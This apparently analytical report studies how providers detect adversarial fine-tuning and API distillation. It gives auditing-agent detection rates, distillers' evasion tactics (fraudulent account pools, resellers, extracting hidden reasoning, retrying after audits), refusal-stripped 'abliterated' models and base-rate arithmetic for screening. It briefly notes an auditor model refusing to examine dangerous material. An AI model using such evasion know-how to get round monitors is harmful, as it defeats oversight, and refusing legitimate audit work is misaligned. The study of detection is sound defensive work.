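Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, had a language model audit completed fine-tuning jobs. They used OpenAI's service to make eight models with deliberately weakened safeguards and five harmless ones. They chose the eight because the training data had passed basic content screening, so the study doesn't measure how much openly harmful data ordinary screening stops.

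The auditor, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, investigated each job and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran each audit 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of altered models and 100 of harmless ones with each set of tools. They chose a cutoff score that flagged at most 1 percent of the audits of harmless models. When the auditor could only read the training examples, it flagged 23.1 percent of the audits of altered models at that cutoff.

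### Testing the adapted model

After training, the provider can test the model before the customer uses it. Microsoft's 2025 procedure tested models for harmful answers before customers could deploy them. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says the company tests all fine-tuned models. These tests can go wrong. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer of a data-analysis tool repeated an earlier fine-tuning job with the same data and settings, and the new model failed a test that the earlier one had passed. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem.

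Egler and colleagues compared several ways of combining tests with the training data. The standard test measured how many of 330 harmful requests the model answered. In the adapted version, the auditor first read the training examples and changed the requests to suit what it found. The table shows the share of altered models that each combination caught.

| What the auditor could use | Caught, with 1% false alarms | Caught, with 5% false alarms |
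|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model before and after tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard test | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training examples | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training examples and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training examples, questions and adapted test | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The above, plus summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The data and the model together were much more informative than either alone, because the examples showed the auditor what to test. A hosted service has both, while an inspector with only the finished model would get results closer to the first two rows. The summaries matter because the auditor could read only one example at a time. A typical audit with two tools took about 24 steps, and if the server run's data came in 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, reading one example per step would cover 0.024 percent of the data.

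An audit with those two tools, the training examples and the questions, cost about $1 and took a few minutes, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. The full set of tools costs more. Egler and colleagues also audited each model ten times and had another auditor make the final decision from the results. With only those two tools, this caught 49.4 percent of the altered models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6 percent for a single audit. Eleven audits at $1 each would add about 6 percent to the price of the server run but would cost far more than the 40-cent desktop run, though a provider could charge a minimum fee.

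The false-alarm rate is the less reliable half of these results. The 1 percent figure comes from one false alarm in 100 audits, which covered only five harmless models. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5 percent. Some of the alarms also had a basis. A model tuned on text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes answered harmful requests that the original would have refused, although its answers weren't very useful. A provider might want to know about that, but would find it hard to justify accusing the customer of anything.

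The 56.2 percent may be out of date, because the auditor is a 2025 model and today's models are much stronger. The choice of model matters: when Egler and colleagues gave the auditor two tools, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 caught 20.3 percent. They avoided Claude Opus 4, a larger model, because its safeguards made it refuse to examine some of the dangerous material, though a provider could probably arrange an exception for its auditors. But people trying to evade the audit also have better models now, and Egler and colleagues expect new methods to appear that their auditor would miss.

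A customer who is caught can try again. If an audit catches 56.2 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that it catches all of three attempts is about 18 percent. Real attempts would not be fully independent, since some kinds of alteration were much easier to catch than others. Still, the audit depends on the identity check before it, because closing an account after the first alarm does little if the customer can open another with a new email address.

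### Watching the model in use

A provider that runs the adapted model can keep checking it after it passes the tests. The provider handles every request and answer, so it can scan them and cut off customers who break its rules. OpenAI warns that an entire organization can lose access after repeated violations. It also asks developers to label their own users with identifiers, and it may block an identifier linked to suspicious requests about biology or chemistry. Logs of requests and answers can also help show whether someone is using a model's answers to train a copy, which the next section covers.

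There are no figures for watching a tuned model in use that are comparable to those for the audits. Egler and colleagues expected it to improve detection but left it for later research. Its main advantage is that the provider doesn't have to recognize the danger in advance. If a closed model passes every test and then starts giving harmful answers, the provider can still switch it off, because the customer never had the weights.

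That advantage disappears when customers run the model on their own machines, because the provider no longer sees the requests. Tinker's terms allow customers to download the weights of the open models they have adapted.

### What the provider doesn't look at

A service that can inspect its customers' data may decide not to. Tinker's terms give the company "the right (but not the obligation)" to review customers' data and use of the service, automatically or by hand. The company promises to keep customers' content confidential and to retain it only as long as it needs it to provide the service or comply with the law. Customers usually have 30 days to export their data after an account closes, and the company may then delete it. An investigator who asks a few months later might find usage records but no training examples.

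These promises are normal for a business service, and customers would not hand over valuable data without them. They also mean that governments do not automatically learn what a provider sees. If a law or court order requires the company to disclose a customer's confidential information, it must warn the customer first where the law allows. The terms do not require it to report a suspicious job. Large customers can negotiate separate agreements, which override the standard terms where they conflict.

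When a customer fine-tunes a model on a cloud platform, the model's developer may see nothing. Microsoft says that it runs these services entirely on its own servers and does not share customers' logs or content with model developers. OpenAI therefore can't watch how someone fine-tunes its model on Azure, and only Microsoft could notice a problem.

Technical protections can also limit what a provider sees. Tinker offers encryption and private network connections, but these mostly protect data from outsiders, because the service still has to process readable examples. The confidential computing described in the previous section could hide the data from the provider as well, which could then learn what was in it only if the customer agreed to run a screening program inside the encrypted environment. A service that installed its software in the customer's own cloud account would see about as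 much as a company renting out bare GPUs.

Providers also answer to different governments. Chinese cloud companies also fine-tune models for customers, and neither the US nor the EU can require them to screen for the same things. If an American service turns a customer away, the customer could try a Chinese one.

The easiest way to avoid these checks, however, is to download an open model and rent a server. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes the company's own 975-billion-parameter model, which it released in July 2026 as full weights and also offered on Tinker. The company's rules of use apply in both places, and its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* covers downloaded weights and modified versions, but the company can't see what people do with a downloaded copy. LoRA training on a model this size would need something like the eight-B200 server described earlier, which costs about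 $68 an hour at Nebius's on-demand price.

### Who would still choose a hosted service?

Most people who fine-tune models have nothing to hide, and a hosted service saves them from having to find GPUs, split a model across them and recover from crashes. Tinker's first customers were researchers with fine-tuning experience, and businesses followed. One of these businesses, the forecasting company Mantic, has trained models to predict world events since Tinker launched, as it describes in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. Customers like these are the easiest to monitor but probably need monitoring the least.

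Some legitimate users can't use such a service. Tinker's standard terms forbid customers to upload health information, financial information and other sensitive data, so a hospital that wanted to train on its discharge notes would need a special agreement, a provider that accepts medical data, or its own machines. The SALUTE and EdgeRunner teams trained on military documents, many of them public, but an army that wanted to add classified ones would have even stronger reasons to train in-house. Privacy rules therefore move some of the most sensitive legitimate training to places the provider can't see, where it looks the same as training that someone wants to hide.

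People with harmful aims also have some reasons to use a hosted service. Anyone who wants to adapt a closed model must use one, since the weights never leave the provider or its cloud partner. Closed models are generally stronger than open ones, so screening matters most there. OpenAI's withdrawal removes one of these routes, which is a more reliable safeguard than an audit that catches just over half of the altered models. Some people will also use a hosted service because they are careless or don't know how to set up a server, and screening can catch them.

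Whether to use a hosted service for an open model depends on the model's size and the customer's skill. Someone who expected a provider to object could easily do the desktop run at home with free software. The server run takes more skill but needs only one rented machine. A trillion-parameter model is much harder to set up, so a hosted service saves the most effort there. A customer who wanted to do the cluster run without hiring engineers might accept the screening, or might trust that a provider with no duty to check would not do so.

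## Where does distillation through an API leave traces?

Most developers sell access to their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its replies. A customer that can't get a closed model's weights can still send the model many questions, save its answers and train another model to imitate them.

Collecting the teacher model's answers through the API leaves records with its developer, which can see who requested them. The developer cannot see the training, which happens elsewhere.

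Developers often distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling another company's model can violate its terms of use. Since early 2026, American developers and the US government have accused several Chinese companies of violating terms in this way on a large scale.

### From an answer to a training example

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing software. It gathers programming tasks, sends each one to the teacher and saves the task with the reply. It can run the repaired code and discard the replies that don't work. The student then trains on the rest.

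The teacher can also write the tasks or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using Anthropic's model Claude as a grader in this way.

The most valuable text is often the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, because a student trained on it can learn the method as well as the result. Developers therefore try to hide it. Anthropic gives customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning, but it says several Chinese companies found ways to extract the full version.

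### The accusations

OpenAI and Google were among three American developers that publicly reported distillation attempts in February 2026. OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers, according to the legal site Just Security. Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, another legal site.

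Anthropic gave the largest figures, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to companies in China or to their foreign subsidiaries, so these accounts broke its rules whatever the companies did with the answers.

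In June, Anthropic told US senators that people linked to Alibaba had made nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, raises Alibaba's figure to more than 151 million for May to July. Including four other companies brings the total to about 190 million. The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping months, so they can't be added together.

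In an April 23 memo to federal agencies, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. The State Department then sent a worldwide warning naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

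The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI followed on September 8 with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and they call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

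China's embassy called the White House's April claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

All the accusers have an interest in the matter. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and supports export controls on chips, but only it has a full record of requests to its own service. The agencies say the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they present this as an inference, without direct evidence of state direction.

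The advisory is not fully independent of Anthropic either. Its finding that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release also appears in Anthropic's February post. But the agencies also name models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Anthropic's logs could not contain requests to those.

### How big is the training run?

If an exchange averages 1,250 tokens, 16 million exchanges give 20 billion tokens. The cluster run trains on them once, which takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The table gives estimates for Anthropic's September counts, calculated the same way and for the same model.

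| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 256 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 5.7 × 10^22 | 8.6 days |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 8.6 × 10^21 | 31 hours |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 4.5 × 10^21 | 17 hours |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 1.3 × 10^21 | 5 hours |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 1.5 × 10^20 | 33 minutes |

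All 190 million exchanges together would take about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, still below the upper limit of 10^23 suggested earlier for a small adaptation run.

The 1,250 tokens per exchange are an assumption. The agencies' "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" suggests an average of roughly that size, but a coding agent can send tens of thousands of tokens in one request. At ten times as many tokens per exchange, Alibaba's run would use 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is no longer small but is only 6 percent of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

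The table may also overstate the amount of training. Anthropic says most of Zhipu's exchanges went into cleaning data the company had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for engineering work, and Moonshot passed many of Claude's answers to its own customers and saved at least some of those answers. Anthropic adds that, in its own research, distillation produced large gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it doesn't give the numbers.

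Collecting the answers can cost more than training on them. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, 20 billion tokens cost $200,000, eight times the cluster run's rental bill. A distiller may pay much less, because gray-market resellers charge a fraction of the official price and some accounts run on stolen payment cards. At four characters a token, the finished dataset takes up only about 80 GB, which fits on a memory stick.

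Anthropic argues that distillation at this scale requires advanced chips, so export controls limit it too. The estimates support this argument only modestly, since 256 H100s are a third of the capacity that requires a license under the November 2026 remote-access rule. The argument is stronger for large reinforcement learning runs and for training the base model, which a distiller still needs.

### Signs in the usage logs

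An API provider normally records the account, the payment method, the IP address, the time, the model and the amount of text. It often also keeps the text for a while, unless the customer has negotiated otherwise. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* and the news site CyberInsider summarize the agencies' list of patterns in these records that suggest someone is collecting training data. The table adds a likely cause and an innocent explanation for each pattern.

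| Sign | Why a distiller might produce it | Who else might |
|---|---|---|
| Use around the clock, with no idle periods | Software sends the requests | A company whose coding agents work overnight |
| A new subscription that reaches its limit at once | The buyer wants as many answers as possible | A developer switching from a rival product |
| Business-scale traffic on consumer subscriptions | A flat fee costs less per token than the API | One person who automates a lot of work |
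| Many accounts with similar timing or payment details | One operator controls them all | An employer that buys accounts for its staff |
| One account in use from many IP addresses | A team or a reseller shares it | A traveler, or a family sharing a password |
| Sudden changes in identifying data | Software rewrites the data to hide its origin | Someone with a new computer or a private network |

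Volume alone can be a strong sign of distillation. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to Anthropic. That is about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds, day and night.

Other campaigns were almost invisible in any single account's activity. Over ten days, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Xiaomi sent 400,000 requests over 20 days from more than 1,500 accounts, or about 13 per account per day. Many office workers ask a chatbot that many questions a day, so a limit on each account's usage would not have caught either campaign.

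The provider has to find out which accounts belong together. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronized patterns. Repeated prompts can also reveal the connection. One request to act as an expert data analyst and explain the reasoning is ordinary, but Anthropic saw variations of such a prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

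Mistakes in identifying distillers matter because the agencies want providers to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers, for example with shallower reasoning or from a weaker model, without telling them. A distiller who knew could switch accounts. The agencies think safety researchers and outside evaluators should get a warning, but the provider first has to recognize them. SecureWorld notes that legitimate heavy users may now wonder whether their own answers are being downgraded.

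### Resellers and purchased conversations

Many of the accused companies used resellers instead of opening accounts themselves. These resellers, known as "transfer stations", offer access to American models in places the developers don't serve. Anthropic found one reseller network that had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

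Shared networks also make it harder to tell which company sent a request. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved to another pool. Anthropic found that some accounts in the new pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Each company's count therefore depends on how well Anthropic sorted the traffic, which outsiders can't check from the totals.

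Requests can also come through cloud platforms and services that pass questions to many models. The developer may then see only the intermediary, which holds the customer's records. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't keep their text. In a case unrelated to distillation, Anthropic describes a platform for biology researchers that used such an arrangement to hide its users' questions.

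Purchased conversations are even harder to detect. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on transcripts bought from data vendors, which got them from intermediaries that had recorded their users' conversations with Claude. In Anthropic's logs, these conversations look like ordinary use because they came from people asking for help. The intermediaries copied them on their own computers, and the users may not have known.

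Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of running a reseller through a shell company that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers from this that MiniMax wanted to collect the conversations for training.

Distilling an open-weight model doesn't require an API. The NSA, CISA and FBI list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, the OpenAI model that EdgeRunner adapted for soldiers. Anyone can download it and generate answers on their own machines, and OpenAI would have no record of them.

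### From a log entry to a trained model

An API provider can use its logs to prove that an account asked for certain answers, and to show that the person behind it probably wanted training data. Alibaba's software, for example, added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between markers before answering. That format is convenient for a training set but of little use to someone who only wants the answer.

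Linking the account to a company takes more evidence. Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata, server details and reports from other companies that saw the same activity. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release, and the timing of its campaign matched its published product plans.

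None of this proves that a particular model learned from the answers. The company might have thrown them away, used them only to test its own model, or trained a version it never released. In Alibaba's case, Anthropic says the transcripts helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it doesn't publish the evidence for this.

Anthropic may have seen some of the training, though, because the accused companies also used Claude for engineering work. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. An AI provider whose coding assistant helps with a run can learn what the data is for, which a power meter can't show. A company doing the training can avoid this by using its own model or an open one for that work.

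The student model's outputs can also provide evidence of distillation. A model that calls itself Claude or repeats phrases Claude often uses was probably trained on some of Claude's text, but its developer may not have collected that text through an API, because the internet now contains a great deal of it.

A hidden watermark in the teacher's answers would be better evidence. Tom Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that if a developer watermarks its model's text by adding a slight statistical bias to its word choices, a student trained on that text picks up traces of the bias. With the student's weights, they could detect these traces with high confidence even if only 5 percent of its training text was watermarked. The method could work on Qwen and Kimi models whose weights are public, but only if the teacher's developer had added the watermark before anyone collected the answers. It also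 wouldn't show whether the student's developer had gathered the text itself or bought it. Anthropic reports no such test on the models it says were distilled.

### What outsiders could check

The NSA, CISA and FBI say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled a list of American models to train its V3 and R1 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out a month later. Neither fits the stated period, and neither could have contributed to the original V3 or R1, which DeepSeek released in December 2024 and January 2025. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek published later, but the advisory doesn't say so. The error, if it is one, doesn't disprove the campaign, but it weakens the advisory as evidence about where a particular model came from.

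The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. SecureWorld observes that the agencies offer no independent accounting. DeepSeek's technical report did state that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

Outsiders might be able to check Anthropic's claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Both companies publish model weights, so a customer who had saved answers from that period could run the published model and calculate how likely it was to have produced them. The model should usually assign a lower probability to text written by Claude than to its own text. The test could be inconclusive because the companies may have been running an unpublished version, and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded only selected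 requests. But it doesn't require access to Anthropic's logs, and several customers could repeat it.

Company registers could help with the claim about MiniMax's shell company, if Anthropic named it.

### What providers share

The agencies believe distillers spread their requests across providers so that no single provider sees the whole campaign. They urge model developers, cloud companies and API resellers to compare IP addresses, web domains, query volumes and timing. For example, if the same 500 addresses send a modest number of requests to each of three developers, each developer may see nothing unusual until the three compare lists.

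Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and that reports from industry partners helped it identify the campaigns it disclosed in February. PC Gamer reported in April that the White House planned to share information with American developers and help them coordinate. SecureWorld points out that the advisory doesn't establish a body to run the exchange or explain what legal protection companies would have. The developers also compete with one another, and their logs contain confidential information about ordinary customers.

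Anthropic can also ask suspicious users to prove their identity, and it bans those who don't. This resembles the know-your-customer checks for rented chips and has a similar weakness, because a reseller can present a genuine identity and pass the model's answers on to someone else.

Governments have fewer options once the answers have left the provider. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation at scale. The November 2026 rule covers access to chips and doesn't appear to apply to a company that only buys a model's answers. Lawfare doubts that the administration's plan will deter Chinese developers. A perfect exchange of logs would help providers close accounts sooner, but it would not recover the saved answers or locate the chips used to train on them.

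## How much legitimate fine-tuning would monitors have to sort through?

A monitor who could see every adaptation run in the world would still have to choose which ones to investigate, and nearly all the runs would be legitimate. Nobody counts the runs, so the best available figures are counts of the models people publish afterward, mostly on Hugging Face.

### Counting published models

Hugging Face hosted 2.43 million public models at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million seven months later, a pace of about 900,000 more a year, according to its summer report as summarized in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026). AI World (2025) reports that developers added more models in 2025 by late August than in all of 2024.

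Many of these models were made without a training run, by quantizing an existing model, converting it for other software, or merging the weights of several models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the lineage of 1.86 million models and found 191,072 fine-tuning links, about one for every ten models, not counting LoRA add-ons published on their own. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 18 direct descendants, of which 5 were fine-tuned and 13 were only quantized.

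Counts of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, the family that people adapt most, depend heavily on definitions. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 in March, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. Its summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448, growing by 180 to 210 a day. That same week Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). Alibaba's figure may include quantized copies and merges, as Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* points out, and perhaps copies on other sites. By the fall report, Hugging Face's count had passed 170,000 (凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026)).

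If 10% to 50% of the 900,000 new models come from training, people publish the results of 90,000 to 450,000 adaptation runs a year.

### What the counts leave out

Counting published models leaves out unsuccessful runs. EdgeRunner, for example, took at least 40 fine-tuning runs to produce one model. If a typical published model takes five attempts, the range becomes 450,000 to 2.3 million runs.

Private models are a bigger gap. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own correspondence has no reason to upload it, and customers of a closed-model service can't upload theirs. OpenAI said in April 2024 that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its service in about eight months. That one company's total is comparable to the whole range for published models. OpenAI is now closing the service.

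Surveys of firms don't show how many fine-tuning runs they do. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 600 American IT managers in 2024 and reported that 9 percent of the models their companies had in production were fine-tuned. This suggests that most firms use models without fine-tuning them, but a percentage of models can't be converted into a number of runs. Hugging Face reports that more than 30 percent of the Fortune 500 have verified accounts, but having an account doesn't show what a company trains.

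A million runs a year is therefore a cautious round number. The true figure could be ten times higher.

### Who adapts models, and why

Businesses usually choose open models because the strongest closed ones are expensive, because they want control over confidential data, and because a specialized model is good enough for many jobs (Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026)). Governments also want to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, and open weights let them fine-tune on local data under their own laws. The most popular models on Hugging Face's *Models* page in late October 2026 included models for translation, biology, reading scanned documents and writing code for 3D graphics. In robotics, thousands of people upload recordings from their own machines for others to train on, and the number of these datasets grew fifteenfold in a year (IT之家's *Hugging Face 开源生态报告：机器人数据集热度跃居第二，仅次于文本生成*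 (2026)).

Monitors can learn little about a run's purpose from its starting model. In 2023, the French company Mistral released a 7-billion-parameter model that others have since adapted to several fields. Yanis Labrak and colleagues adapted it to medicine using papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. Pierre Colombo and colleagues adapted it to law using more than 30 billion tokens of legal text, and the French team in the 2025 competition adapted it to defense.

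Monitors can also learn little from the method and hardware. Colombo's team made its legal model with continued pretraining and then fine-tuning on questions and answers, and Park and colleagues used the same two steps for American military doctrine. The military project also used less specialist text than Baseten's clinical note-taking test. A monitor that knew only the model, the chips and the hours could not tell which of these runs broke a ban on military adaptation.

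### A million runs and a hundred violations

Suppose that 100 of the million runs break a rule (an invented number, since nobody knows the real one) and that a detector catches 99 percent of prohibited runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of permitted ones.

The detector catches 99 of the 100 prohibited runs. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,900 permitted runs, which is 9,999. Investigators receive 10,098 cases, and about one in 102 is a violation. Permitted runs outnumber prohibited ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are violations.

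In general, if p is the share of runs that are prohibited, c the share of those that the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flagged runs that are real = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last row uses the best single audit from Egler and colleagues' study of hosted fine-tuning, which caught 56.2 percent of altered models.

| Assumption | Runs flagged | Prohibited runs caught | Real cases |
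|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10,098 | 99 | 1 in 102 |
| 10 million runs a year | 100,098 | 99 | 1 in 1,011 |
| Detector catches only half | 10,049 | 50 | 1 in 201 |
| False alarms at 0.1% | 1,099 | 99 | 1 in 11 |
| False alarms at 0.01% | 199 | 99 | 1 in 2 |
| 10,000 prohibited runs | 19,800 | 9,900 | 1 in 2 |
| Egler and colleagues' audit, 1% false alarms | 10,055 | 56 | 1 in 179 |

The false-alarm rate matters most. Doubling the share of violations that the detector catches would only double the share of alerts that are real, while false alarms could in principle fall a hundredfold. But a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent is hard to prove. To be 95 percent confident of it, researchers would have to test the detector on about 30,000 harmless runs without a single false alarm. Egler and colleagues had five harmless models.

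Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry program doesn't belong in this table because it is meant to detect training of any kind. It would flag about 989,000 of the million runs, and only one in 10,000 of those would be a run that monitors are trying to find.

The number of violations depends on what the rule forbids. Of the 30 models on the first page of Hugging Face's October list, four had labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which mean that someone had removed the model's refusals. One of these showed 1.73 million downloads. If a rule banned such models, violations would be common, and a monitor could find many of them by searching for those labels. Some ways of removing refusals need no training, so a detector of training would miss them. Legitimate runs would outnumber violations most under rules against rare and secret conduct, such as adapting a model for a covert weapons program.

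### What screening everyone would cost

If each case took ten hours, 56 full-time investigators could handle ten thousand cases a year. Ten million runs would require about 560 investigators, which a national regulator could pay for. The heavier burden would fall on the 9,999 innocent people and companies who would have to prove they did nothing wrong.

To clear a run, an investigator would usually need to see the training data, which is often a company's most valuable or most private asset. Collecting that data creates a target for thieves. Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source* reports that hackers who broke into Fireworks, a company that trains and runs open models for customers, got some customers' datasets and unfinished model weights. Fireworks was one of at least nine AI development platforms that reported break-ins in October 2026. A government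 archive of data from 10,000 suspicious runs would be worth more to a thief than any of those platforms. If the archive held a hospital's discharge notes, a leak would also harm the patients.

Review delays matter because fine-tuning is quick. A two-day review would make the five-hour server run take about ten times as long. Teams also train repeatedly. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate and 40 runs, a project like EdgeRunner's would have a 33 percent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. If the errors instead come from something in the data that the runs share, the detector might flag all 40.

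Large companies have lawyers to deal with this, but much of the work on open models comes from people without them. Independent developers accounted for 39 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025. Irene Solaiman, who heads public policy there, fears that repeated attacks could force open platforms to restrict access. Clubic notes that if only verified members could publish, independent researchers and hobbyists would find it harder to take part. Registration for monitoring would have the same effect. It might also make people publish less, and monitors would then lose their best count of fine-tuning.

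### Narrowing the pool first

Monitors would not have to screen every run. They could select runs by customer, base model or data before applying a detector, much as tax authorities audit only some taxpayers.

If these criteria keep 80 of the 100 prohibited runs and only 1 percent of the permitted ones, the same detector flags 79 prohibited runs and about 100 permitted ones, so 44 percent of the flagged runs are violations. Monitors miss 21 violations instead of one, but that seems worthwhile because the caseload falls from 10,098 to 179. If violators learn the criteria and adjust so that only 20 of the 100 prohibited runs still fit, however, monitors catch 20, and 17 percent of the flagged runs are violations.

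Base model size looks like the easiest criterion for filtering runs. Among models of known size, those above 100 billion parameters account for 1 percent of all downloads from Hugging Face, and those below 1 billion for 83 percent. If fine-tuning followed the same pattern, a rule covering only the largest models would exclude 99 percent of runs. Such a rule makes sense if the worry is a capability that only the largest models have, but it would have missed the adaptation of Qwen3-8B to military doctrine.

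Selecting by the base model's country of origin works less well. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters that appeared in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted, compressed or converted from Chinese ones.

Monitors also have to know the base model, which on Hugging Face is reported by the uploader. By Laufer and colleagues' count, about 21 percent of fine-tuned models descend from another fine-tuned model, so a label may name only the immediate parent. Uploaders are also not always careful with inherited license terms. The license changed in about 15 percent of parent-child pairs with recorded licenses, usually toward looser terms. Google's Gemma license requires people to pass on its terms, yet descendants of Gemma models that changed license most often switched to one without that requirement.

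Researchers can also work out a model's ancestry from its weights. The method in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that the researcher has every model in the family. Private models break that assumption, as do abandoned runs whose weights someone later trained further.

Hosted services normally see the customer, the base model and the data together, so they could plausibly reach the 44 percent in the example. Monitors would have far less information for selecting runs on rented GPUs and home computers.

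### How banks screen at scale

Banks have screened customers' transactions for decades. US banks and other financial businesses must send a suspicious activity report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when a transaction looks like money laundering or another crime. In fiscal 2024 they filed 4.7 million of these, or 12,870 a day, along with 20.5 million routine reports of large cash transactions, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops* gives 4.8 million suspicious activity reports for fiscal 2025, while Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) counts 4.1 million for the calendar year. Each of these totals is more than 400 times the 10,098 cases in the example, so volume alone doesn't rule out mass screening.

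Few of the reports lead directly to a case. In fiscal 2023, investigations of terrorism, organized crime, corruption and similar offenses involved 21,927 suspicious activity reports (RegReport, 2024). Financial businesses filed about 4.6 million that year, so roughly one in 210 contributed. This ratio understates the reports' value, because other agencies also use them and some become useful years later. The two kinds of report were directly linked to 15.4 percent of the FBI's active investigations. Bramwell (2026), in *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*, gives 94 percent for the US tax agency's criminal investigators in fiscal 2025.

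Investigators seem to use the reports mainly as an archive to search once they have a suspect. They could use records from hosted services and cloud companies the same way for fine-tuning, which would cost less than investigating every alarm.

Banks also select by risk, and FinCEN (2026) publishes advisories on current threats to help them focus their monitoring. One FinCEN analysis identified 67,540 suspicious activity reports connected with suspected human smuggling from 2023 to 2025, about half a percent of all those filed in that period. The warning signs included travel agencies that might be moving migrants and senders with no verifiable relationship to the recipients (GRC Report's *FinCEN Says Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion*). Investigators learned these signs from many earlier cases. Monitors have few confirmed cases of prohibited fine-tuning to learn from, and none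 for most of the rules under discussion, because those rules don't exist yet.

In the smuggling analysis, banks and similar institutions filed only about 3 percent of the reports but accounted for 61 percent of the money, so an investigator who started with them could cover most of the money by reading few reports. Monitors can't prioritize fine-tuning runs the same way by sorting them by compute, because a run's size is a poor guide to the harm it could do.

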